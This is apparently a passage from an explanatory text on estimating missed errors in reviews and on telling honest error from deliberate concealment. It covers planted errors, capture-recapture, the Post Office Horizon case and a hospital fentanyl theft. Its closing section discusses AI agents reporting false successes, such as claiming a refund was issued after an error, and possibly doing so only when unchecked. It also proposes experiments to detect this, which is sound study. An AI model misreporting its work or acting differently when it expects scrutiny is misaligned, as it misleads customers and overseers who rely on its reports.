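Sampling by type distorts the overall error rate. If all five end-of-month entries are wrong and the rest are right, 10% of the sample is wrong but only 2% of the month's entries are. To correct for this, the manager multiplies each type's error rate by its share of all contracts and adds the results.

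The method also works only if the manager sorts by whatever causes the error. A tool that reads Word files badly will make mistakes under all ten wordings, and if Word files are rare, the sample may contain none. The manager can guard against this by choosing some of the sample at random. A sample of 50 could have four contracts of each wording and ten random ones, and the chance of catching the clause would still be at least 87%.

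### Planted errors

To learn the detection rate, the company can plant some errors itself. Someone who is not reviewing the work changes 20 correct entries, keeps a list of them and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 12, their detection rate is 12/20 = 60%. Suppose they also find nine real errors. If they are equally good at finding both, the number of real errors was about

9 / 0.6 = 15

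so they missed about six.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), trace this method to a 1972 report by Mills at IBM, who proposed planting faults in software before testing it. They also cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers in the example find 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, there were 30 real errors, and the reviewers missed 21 instead of six.

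Twenty planted errors is also a small sample. If a review finds 12 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the number of real errors could be anywhere from 12 to 23, even if the planted errors are perfectly realistic.

It helps to plant several kinds of error and count each kind separately. Suppose that ten of the 20 are typing slips, such as "300 days" for "30 days", and ten are misread clauses. The reviewers find all ten slips but only two of the misread clauses, which is still 60% overall. If their nine real finds are six slips and three misread clauses, a better estimate is

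6 / 1.0 + 3 / 0.2 = 21

real errors, and all 12 that they missed are misread clauses. But nobody can plant a kind of error that they haven't thought of. A manager who has never heard of end-of-month terms will plant typing slips and conclude that the reviewers are excellent.

Planting errors can also change how people search. In the experiments on rare targets, volunteers were less likely to miss a target when targets were common, so reviewers may do better during a test than in an ordinary month. The company can reduce this effect by planting a few errors all the time. It must also prevent planted entries from paying a supplier on the wrong date, for instance by working on a copy, and remove any planted errors that the reviewers miss, such as the other eight if they found 12 of the 20.

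### False threats on airport X-rays

Airport baggage screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images but almost never see a real one. Many airports continuously test them with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of such an object to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener learns straight away whether the object was real, and the system records the share of planted images that each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

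Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some images showed the object in an impossible position, such as piercing the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those of bags and suitcases.

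Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The unrealistic images can have raised the figure by at most about six percentage points, because even if the screeners caught every one of them, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. But a realistic image may also be easier to detect than a real threat, because a smuggler tries to hide the object and the software does not. The raters had also rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may have accepted images that look wrong in ways they couldn't recognise.

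The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more projected threats also do better in certification tests. An accounts department could likewise plant errors to see which reviewers need help with end-of-month terms, even if it doesn't trust the exact percentages.

Covert tests with real objects can produce far worse results. Undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past screening 95% of the time, according to an earlier ABC News report cited by Good Morning America. Those tests took place in another country and covered the whole screening process, not just the person at the X-ray machine, so the difference from 88% doesn't measure how much the projected images overstate screeners' performance.

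Someone also has to collect the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading had kept airports' projection scores out of the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) national database, so the TSA could make only limited use of them to improve training. GAO also reported that the TSA considered the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes, in which role players tested screeners, to be unreliable.

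### Estimates from two reviewers

The company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 of the errors were found by both. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all errors. If so, the work contains about 30 errors, and since the two reviewers found 25 between them, they missed about five.

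| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer missed it | 5 | 5 (estimated) |

In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way biologists count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

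Both reviewers have to record which errors they found, not just how many. Someone should then remove the false alarms, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one and unmatched findings make the estimate too high. Twenty wrong entries with one cause should count as one error, because a reviewer who understands the clause will recognise the error in every entry.

If the reviewers find none of the same errors, the formula divides by zero. This happened in *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted work. In one of its examples, the person or tool that built the work caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors, while the auditor caught nearly all. When two reviewers look for such different things, a lack of overlap doesn't mean many errors remain.

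A more common problem is that both reviewers overlook the same errors. If the work in the example contains another ten that neither can recognise, the true total is 40, but the estimate is still 30. Errors that are merely hard to see have a similar effect. Take 100 errors and two reviewers who each miss 40%, with the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example. Each finds 60 and they have 48 in common, so the estimate is

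60 × 60 / 48 = 75

They have already found 72 between them. The company would conclude that three errors remain, when 28 do.

Song's experiment with AI reviewers used 150 planted errors, so the formula's estimate can be checked against the true total. Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula estimates a total of about 102 from these counts. The two reviewers found 85 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about 17, but they actually missed 65.

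### Evidence from software inspection

Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. The inspectors had worked separately on eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The known defects in these documents included some found only during later development. The researchers formed every possible team of two inspectors, then of three and so on, and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

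The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas tested was accurate enough to use. The best one for three inspectors typically erred by more than 27%. With four or more, formulas that account for some defects being harder to find than others typically erred by 5% to 16%. The known total would also omit any defect that nobody at NASA noticed, so the real shortfall may be larger.

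Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. To make a similar correction, the contract company would need to compare its earlier estimates with the errors found later.

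Few companies will assign four people to the same contracts. But a company may only want to know whether the work needs another review, and a rough estimate can be enough for that. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, with 30 defects in every document. They varied how hard the defects were to find and how good the two inspectors were. A version of the formula with a correction for small numbers led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. In the example with 20 and 15 finds, this version gives

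(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

El-Emam and Laitenberger illustrate the point with a document in which the inspectors found 20 of the 30 defects. An estimate of 24 defects makes it seem that they found 83%, when they found 67%. If the company's minimum is 57%, the average that a review of earlier research found for software inspections, the company still correctly decides not to repeat the inspection. But if the minimum is 70%, the other threshold in the simulation, the same estimate leads the company to skip a repeat inspection that it should do.

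None of the simulated situations included a defect that neither inspector could find. For silent errors, it is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. If the estimated number of remaining errors is high, the company should review the work again, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Testing the automated checks

An automated check can have a detection rate of zero without anyone noticing, because a check that never runs looks much like one that finds nothing. In the assistant system Wu built, a program looked for each check's code in a particular field of a file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so for months the program ran an empty instruction and reported a pass. Wu then added a new check and tested it by deliberately causing the fault it was supposed to detect. The check still passed, which led Wu to the other empty ones.

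Wu now tests every new check this way before relying on it, and undoes the fault afterwards. The practice also exposed checks that searched the program for a phrase and found it in their own code. Separately, the summary of results counted only checks marked "fail". Crashed checks were marked "error", so the summary showed that everything was in order.

A check that works may still cover the wrong things. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause was of a kind that no check had covered. The checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of similar future failures for 13 of the 15 incidents.

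Wu selected incidents that had already got past the checks, so we should expect a prevention rate near zero. The audit can't show how many other failures the checks had stopped. Wu and an AI assistant also made the judgments themselves, including what counts as a similar failure. The contrast is still useful because it suggests that checks are good at keeping known errors from returning and poor at finding new kinds.

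In another exercise, Wu deliberately caused 16 faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added checks for the faults an earlier run missed. The final score shows that those gaps are closed, but not whether the system would catch other faults.

The contract company can test its comparison program by putting one wrong entry a month in the first tool's file, on a test contract that pays nobody. If the program is mistakenly comparing that file with a copy of itself, it will report no differences, which looks like perfect agreement between the two models. The wrong entry would be in both copies, so the program would raise no alert, which would show that something is broken. The test should also check that the alert reaches the person who handles it, since alerts may still be going to someone who has left the company.

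### Comparing the work with its outcomes

Reviewers, planted errors and automated checks all depend on somebody being able to recognise a right answer. Outcomes can reveal an error nobody has imagined. For example, comparing payments with the due dates on suppliers' invoices would expose the misreading of the clause even if every clerk and both models had made it.

Totals are too coarse to reveal this error. In the sixth month, the company pays 120 of its 6,000 invoices on the wrong date. If the invoices are of similar size, that is 2% of the month's payments, which ordinary variation can easily hide. Invoices dated near the end of the month are also paid only a day or two early. However, sorting the same figures by payment wording shows that the company pays one group of suppliers early almost every time.

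People seldom complain about early payments, so a month without complaints is evidence only against late ones. A reconciliation, which compares two records that ought to agree, can catch both kinds of error. It has to use the original figures, not a forecast that someone has adjusted to match the payments.

The same approach works for tasks that should have happened. Wu wrote a program that compares the list of jobs the system is supposed to run with its actual schedule, which exposes jobs that nobody has scheduled. At first the program also corrected any differences, and a bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times. Wu then restricted it to reporting. A company that lets its reconciliation software correct the accounts could have the same problem and might also lose the evidence of what went wrong.

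However, outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive. The first wrong payment goes out about a month after the invoice. To learn the truth about transactions that a risk-scoring system lets through, a company has to investigate a few of them at random.

Once an outcome exposes an error, the company can measure how often its reviewers had caught that error in real work. Reviewers who sampled 50 entries a month for six months would have seen about six with the misread clause. If they approved all six, their detection rate for this error was almost certainly below 40%, since a reviewer who recognises 40% of such errors would miss six in a row less than 5% of the time.

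## Telling an honest error from deliberate concealment

A reviewer who approves six misread clauses in a row may not have noticed that any were misread, or may have noticed at the second and said nothing because they had already signed for the first. The company sees the same six approvals either way. Training would help reviewers who don't know the rule, but not those who know it and keep quiet.

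Auditors face the same question when they find a wrong figure in a company's accounts. The latest international rules are in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Under this standard, a misstatement comes from either fraud or error, depending on whether the underlying action was intentional. Fraud also requires deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, so a manager who plants a wrong due date to test the reviewers acts intentionally but commits no fraud.

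The IAASB considers fraud harder to detect than error because people may hide it. They can forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. If several people collude, their false evidence looks persuasive because it agrees. Fraud by managers is harder still, because they can often override the controls that would stop other employees. A check that reliably catches errors may therefore miss fraud.

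Auditors don't decide whether anyone has broken the law, and sometimes they can't tell fraud from error. The IAASB concedes that this is difficult when a figure depends on judgment, as an accounting estimate does. The contract company has an easier task because the contract states the correct due date, but it still has to find out who knew the entry was wrong.

### Four states

What a person knows about an error, and what they do about it, can put them in one of four states.

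| State | What the person knows and does | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Believes the output is correct | The clerk reads "30 days" and approves it |
| Aware and silent | Knows of the error and doesn't mention it | The clerk sees that the company is paying early and tells nobody |
| Misreporting | Knows of the error and says something false about it | Asked about the payment terms, the clerk says they are all correct |
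| Actively hiding | Takes steps to keep others from finding the error | The clerk replaces a contract in the archive with an altered copy |

Silence is the hardest of these to judge. The clerk may assume that the finance team already knows, or may have told a manager who did nothing. Neither is concealment, because the clerk isn't trying to keep anyone from learning of the error. Likewise, NASA's engineers knew for years that the shuttle's seals were eroding, but they discussed it openly. A clerk who keeps quiet to avoid blame, however, is concealing the error, even if the clerk gains no money and no auditor would call it fraud.

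A person can go from being honestly mistaken to concealing an error while the error itself stays the same. Suppose the tool starts misreading the clause in January, the clerk notices in April, and in June the clerk tells the manager that all the terms are correct. The entries from January and June look identical. An investigator therefore needs to know when the error began and when each person learned of it. The clerk was honest for the first three months, so it would be wrong to treat the whole six months as deceit.

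The IAASB describes a similar drift in company accounts, where managers may start with small adjustments to their assumptions and, under pressure, go on to commit serious fraud. It also warns that otherwise honest people can commit fraud if the pressure is great enough, so an employee's good record doesn't rule out deliberate concealment.

### How each responds to a check

An honest error doesn't change when someone checks for it. An AI tool that misreads an end-of-month clause will also misread it during an audit, so a manager can announce a review a month ahead, explain how it will work and still find the error. Someone deliberately hiding a wrong can use that month to prepare.

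Deliberate concealment undermines the sampling formulas, which assume a reviewer has a fixed chance of recognising each wrong entry. When somebody is hiding the wrong entries, that chance depends on what they know about the check, and a larger sample may not help. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to include something unpredictable in the type, timing or extent of their checks. They might count the stock at a warehouse without warning, or telephone suppliers as well as writing to them. In the accounts department, the manager could choose the 50 entries on a random day and fetch the contracts from the archive instead of asking the clerk for them.

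Rotation helps catch an honest error when the newcomer knows something the previous clerk did not. It can expose deliberate concealment even when the newcomer has no special knowledge, because it removes the person who has to keep up the cover. Banks require two weeks of leave for this reason, and the IAASB lists a lack of compulsory leave for people in key control posts as a condition that makes theft easier.

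If the company is looking for honest errors, the departing clerk should therefore be easy to reach. If it suspects concealment, the clerk should stay away at first, because he or she can steer the newcomer away from files that might reveal it. The handover test described earlier suits both purposes, because the newcomer redoes the old cases before speaking to the clerk.

A clerk's absence doesn't expose every deliberate concealment. A false balance that somebody has to adjust every day may be discovered within a week, but an altered contract can stay in the archive with no further work. A colleague who is in on the scheme can also cover for the absent clerk.

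### What an investigator can test

None of the following questions can settle the matter alone, because each kind of evidence for concealment also has innocent explanations.

| Question | Suggests an honest error | Suggests concealment | Innocent explanation for the suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it begin? | With a software update or new contract wording | With one person's arrival or a new bonus target | A new clerk and a new version of the tool may arrive in the same month |
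| Whom does it benefit? | People with no link to whoever made the entries | The person who made the entries, or an associate | Any error that moves money benefits somebody |
| Did anyone change the records? | The originals and logs are complete | Someone edited files after their supposed completion, or logs are missing | Moving files can change their dates, and faults can delete logs |
| Does it vary with scrutiny? | The error rate is the same in announced and surprise checks | The error disappears when people expect a check | People take more care when they know someone will look |
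| What did people say about it? | They raised doubts early and gave consistent answers | Their answers changed, or contradicted what they had read | People forget, and frightened people explain themselves badly |

In the contract example, the errors begin with the first contract that has the end-of-month clause, whoever is on duty. If they began in May, when the clerk changed but the tool and contract wording did not, the investigator would have reason to look at the new clerk's work.

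The early payments benefit 20 new suppliers a month, which have nothing in common except the wording of their contracts. They would look more like deliberate concealment if only one supplier benefited and its address matched an employee's. The IAASB suggests searching for such matches by computer. Errors that all go in the same direction are much weaker evidence of concealment, because a systematic error always has this effect; here, every misread clause makes the company pay early.

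An error in somebody's favour can also be unintentional. A manager who rechecks only the disappointing figures will end up with flattering errors without planning any. Auditors review managers' earlier estimates for signs of bias, which the IAASB (2025) considers fraudulent when managers intend to mislead.

The investigator should copy the records before asking anyone questions, so that later edits will show. The IAASB lists warning signs such as duplicate serial numbers, an electronic document edited after it was supposedly final, and audit logs that somebody has switched off. The investigator can also compare the company's copy of a contract with one obtained directly from the supplier, not through the clerk. If only the supplier's copy has the end-of-month clause, the difference needs an explanation.

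A missing or falsely reassuring record doesn't by itself indicate that a person hid something. The "concealers" in the system Wu studied were unintentional technical faults.

To test whether an error varies with scrutiny, the investigator can compare surprise checks with announced ones. Suppose that surprise checks keep finding about 10% of one group's entries wrong, but an announced check of 50 entries finds none. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of that clean result would be

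0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

so something has probably changed. The tool's misreading can't explain the change, because the tool doesn't know about the check. A clerk who types the entries by hand could explain it innocently, by taking more care that week.

People's statements matter most when the investigator can also find out what they knew at the time. The clerk who said in June that all the terms were correct may have believed it. But if that clerk had overwritten the tool's date for one end-of-month contract in April, he or she already understood the clause by then.

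The few per cent that somebody adds to the cash forecast is more ambiguous. It hides the early payments as effectively as a cover-up would, but a clerk could add it in good faith to allow for what looks like a quirk of the system. A note in the forecast file explaining the addition would suggest good faith, since people seldom document what they are trying to hide. The investigator should question people separately and early, because comparing their accounts reveals little once they have agreed on a story.

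Whether an error was honest or deliberately concealed determines where to search next. If the error is honest, the company looks for every contract with the same wording. If someone concealed it, the company has to recheck whatever that person entered, approved or explained, including the handover notes. Auditors who find fraud must similarly reconsider the evidence and assurances they have already received. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, they must also consider what it means for earlier audits.

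### A worked example

Suppose the company has found that 5% of the errors it investigates involve concealment. Of 1,000 investigated errors, 50 would involve concealment and 950 would be honest. These figures and those that follow are invented.

An investigator now finds an altered record. Suppose that this happens in 40% of concealment cases and in 2% of honest ones, so it is 20 times likelier under concealment. It would then turn up in 20 of the 50 concealment cases and in 19 of the 950 honest ones. The chance that this case involves concealment is

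20 / (20 + 19) ≈ 51%

If the investigator finds only that the clerk gave vague answers, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose that 60% of people who conceal an error answer vaguely, but so do 30% of honest people. Vague answers would then occur in 30 concealment cases and 285 honest ones:

30 / (30 + 285) ≈ 10%

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. A 5% chance of concealment is odds of 1 to 19. The investigator multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under concealment than under an honest error. The starting estimate therefore matters as much as the evidence. A ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 19, or 51%, and a ratio of 2 gives 2 to 19, or about 10%.

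| Chance of concealment before the evidence | After evidence twice as likely under concealment | After evidence 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |

A 51% chance that someone deliberately concealed an error is a good reason to secure the records and ask more questions, but not to accuse them, because almost half of the people in that position would be innocent.

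If the altered record and the vague answers are independent pieces of evidence, their ratios multiply to 40 and the chance of concealment rises to 68%. They are not independent if a move to a new computer system changed the file's date, because an honest clerk would then be vague about why it changed, and the investigator would be counting the effects of one accident as separate evidence. Evidence can also lower the estimate. Suppose the investigator finds the altered record and an old email in which the clerk asked the manager about the odd cash forecast. If such an email is five times less likely under concealment than under an honest error, the chance of concealment falls from 51% to 17%.

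An investigator with a suspect in mind can easily forget to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if the suspect were honest. In the example, 2% of honest cases have an altered record. An investigator who assumes that figure is zero will treat any altered record as proof of guilt.

### Software errors taken for theft

For more than ten years, the British Post Office in effect made this assumption about the subpostmasters who ran its branches. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch had less, its subpostmaster had to make up the difference.

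Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system sometimes made its calculated figure wrong. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), which opens the first volume of its final report, describes the resulting losses as "illusory rather than real". A false shortfall looked the same on the screen as a theft. Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. About 1,000 subpostmasters faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and many thousands of people were held responsible for losses that had never happened.

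An invented example shows how much depended on trusting the software. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches and staff steal from ten of them in a year. If the accounting system never makes a mistake, and staff never miscount, there will be ten shortfalls and every one will be a theft. If the system also creates a false shortfall at one in 200 of the honest branches, there will be about 50 more. The chance that a given shortfall is a theft then drops from 100% to

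10 / (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

The system would still be right at 99.5% of the honest branches, which a manager might well call reliable.

Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon, but to no effect. They could not dispute a figure within Horizon, so they had to call a helpline, and the Post Office then treated the contested sums as undisputed debts. The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) describes how some subpostmasters paid these sums with their own or borrowed money. Others could not pay, and falsified their accounts to cover a shortfall they did not believe was their fault.

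Those subpostmasters were hiding shortfalls, but in many cases a software error they had no part in had caused them. The falsified accounts were much weaker evidence of theft than they would seem to an investigator, because honest subpostmasters also had a reason to falsify them. They believed they would lose their posts if they didn't make good the shortfall.

Fujitsu had better evidence in its complete record of the keystrokes at each branch and its logs of known faults, and the Post Office had a contractual right to all of it. As far as the court knew, none of the 42 people whose appeals it heard had received any of the fault logs when the Post Office prosecuted them. Years later, it also emerged that Fujitsu could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, so an altered record did not necessarily mean that someone at the branch had altered it.

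The Post Office's own conduct gives stronger reason to ask whether errors were concealed. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. Internal Post Office documents, the earliest from November 2000, show that some of its staff blamed Horizon for at least some of the discrepancies. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that senior and junior employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the original system could make such errors. The distinction matters because someone who should have known but didn't was not deliberately concealing the errors.

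The Court of Appeal was less cautious about the company as a whole. It concluded that the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability, yet kept insisting that the system was robust and did not adequately disclose the problems to the people it prosecuted. This conduct is misreporting in the terms used here. The judges inferred the motive from the company's consistent lack of openness, which they could explain only by a strong reluctance to let other subpostmasters find out about the problems.

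An internal report from August 2010 shows how difficult it is to judge intent from a single document. In it, the head of product and branch accounting called Horizon robust and considered whether to commission an independent review to reassure others. The report advised against a review, warning that the company would have to disclose any investigation in court and that any sign of doubt would mean halting all its prosecutions. Someone who knew that Horizon was faulty might have written this, but so might someone who trusted it and dreaded the disruption. Either way, the company had no independent review until 2012.

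The same report treated past convictions as evidence that the subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was not at fault. But those convictions depended on Horizon's figures, so they could not confirm that the figures were right, and each new conviction made the system look more reliable without testing it.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants. It upheld the other three because the cases against them had not depended on Horizon's data. The software fault therefore did not clear everyone, and the judges had to examine each case separately.

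More checking inside the company would probably not have ended the affair much sooner, because people who could have acted knew of the faults early on. Outsiders had to force the matter into the open, among them the magazine *Computer Weekly*, members of Parliament and hundreds of subpostmasters who sued.

The intentions of particular employees remain unsettled. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published only one volume of its final report and is giving the people it may criticise a chance to respond. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and still preparing files for prosecutors, who will decide on charges.

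### A theft that the monitoring software missed

At Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, a nurse anaesthetist concealed his theft of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, while the software meant to expose it made a silent error. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, which draws on an order from the state's nursing board, reports he admitted that from March 2025 he had taken fentanyl left over after operations. He took it once or twice a week at first and daily by June.

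The hospital used Sentri7, an AI-supported program that looks for missing drugs and other signs of theft, but for months it failed to alert the hospital. Around 30 June, colleagues reported that the nurse was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and the hospital dismissed him. An audit then found about five times when the program had not flagged missing drugs, along with other mismatches between the drugs dispensed and those recorded as waste.

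The colleagues succeeded because they could observe the nurse, whereas the program had only records. This means of discovery was specific to the theft, since it depended on the drug's effects on the person taking it. A clerk who approves misread payment terms shows no such physical signs.

The nurse admitted taking the fentanyl, but that did not explain why the program missed it. The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the program, said it has no such phase, though she was speaking generally, not about Erlanger. A drug-security pharmacist at another hospital suspects that such programs work less well in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Another specialist wondered whether the hospital had used the program incorrectly. If the cause is systematic, the dismissal did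 not remove it, and the program could miss another theft.

Earlier evidence for the program was encouraging but limited. In a 2022 study, it identified all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs at ten hospitals, one week to 18 months sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that owned the program at the time. Because the test used known thieves, it also couldn't show how many thefts both the program and the hospitals had missed.

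Neither the hospital nor Wolters Kluwer would explain what had gone wrong. That is weak evidence of concealment, because a company with nothing to hide may also follow its lawyers' advice not to comment. Whatever the reason for their silence, another hospital with the same fault is unlikely to hear about it, because hospitals do not have to report failures of such software to anyone.

### Can an AI tool conceal an error?

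The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act by individuals, which excludes software. But if an AI agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way without having issued one, the customer is no better off than if a dishonest clerk had said it. The false successes that Advani counted in simulated customer service look like misreporting to an outside observer.

A false claim counts as misreporting only if the agent had information that contradicted it. A company can often check this without a theory of what goes on inside the model, because the log contains the messages the agent received. If the agent wrote "refund issued" after the refund system returned an error, it had contradicting information. If the refund system wrongly returned a success code, the agent only passed on what it had received, and the fault is in the refund system.

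The next step is to see whether the false report is consistent. Suppose the company gives the agent the same failed refund many times, with the same error message, and *q* is the share of runs in which it reports success. Count a false report as 1 and a truthful one as 0. Statisticians divide the average squared error into the square of the *bias*, which is the steady part of the error, and the *variance*, which is the part that changes from run to run:

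*q* = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Variance therefore makes up a share 1 − *q* of the total error, where *q* is the fraction of runs in which the agent reports success. If the agent reports success in 10% of runs, 90% of the error is inconsistency, which looks more like a slip than a policy. If it reports success in 98% of runs, only 2% is inconsistency, and something steady must be causing the rest.

An AI system can repeat an error consistently without having an aim. The contract tool enters "30 days" for every end-of-month clause, but this doesn't suggest that it is trying to pay suppliers early. If the errors served an aim, they would change with the circumstances. For example, an agent that pursued high customer ratings might claim success only when the customer would believe it, and admit failure when the claim would be found out.

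Advani's results could fit this description, since false success was far rarer in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. With a human employee, this pattern would suggest to an investigator that the false reports vary with scrutiny. But a customer who checks can also tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work, giving it new information and a chance to correct itself.

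An experiment could separate the two explanations. In some runs, the agent would learn at the start that the customer can check the result, but the customer would never report back. In others, the agent would get no warning, but the customer would report back. If the warning alone reduced false claims of success, the agent's reports would depend on whether it expects a check. If only the customer's report reduced them, the simpler explanation would be enough.

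People disagree about whether even a clear result would show intent. Some argue that it would, because we can only infer anyone's intent from their behaviour. We judge a clerk's intent this way, and the Court of Appeal attributed knowledge and reluctance to the Post Office, a company with no single mind, because of how it had behaved. On this view, if an agent makes false reports only where nobody will check them, and still does so when the task is reworded, "concealment" describes its behaviour as well as any other word.

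The opposing view is that behaviour reveals intent in people only because we know how honest people behave. A clerk who reads a refusal and then writes "refund issued" is almost certainly lying or badly distracted. A language model may write the same sentence because conversations in its training data usually end with the problem solved. The clerk might be 20 times likelier to write the false sentence when intending to deceive than when making an honest error, while the model might be hardly any likelier. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle whether it intended to deceive, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the claim. The model that invented a platform crisis from Wu's error messages could invent a motive just as easily.

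The second view is more convincing for a single false report, because many ordinary causes could produce the same sentence. It is less convincing if false reports still vary with whether the agent expects to be checked, even after researchers have ruled out differences in the task and in the information the agent receives.

Accounts staff can compare the agent's claims with the payment system's records before they know whether a false report was an honest error or deliberate concealment. The cause does matter when they choose a remedy. Repeating the task may expose false reports that vary from run to run, but it will not expose an error that recurs every time. If the reports depend on whether the agent expects a check, a good result in an announced test is weak evidence of how it does ordinary work, and the company needs surprise checks for the tool as well as for its staff.

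A person can also use a tool to conceal something. If a manager instructs the tool to leave certain suppliers out of the list of unusual payments, the omission is deliberate even though the software carries it out. The handover notes should already include a dated copy of the tool's instructions, which would show when that instruction appeared. An investigator could then ask who added it and why.
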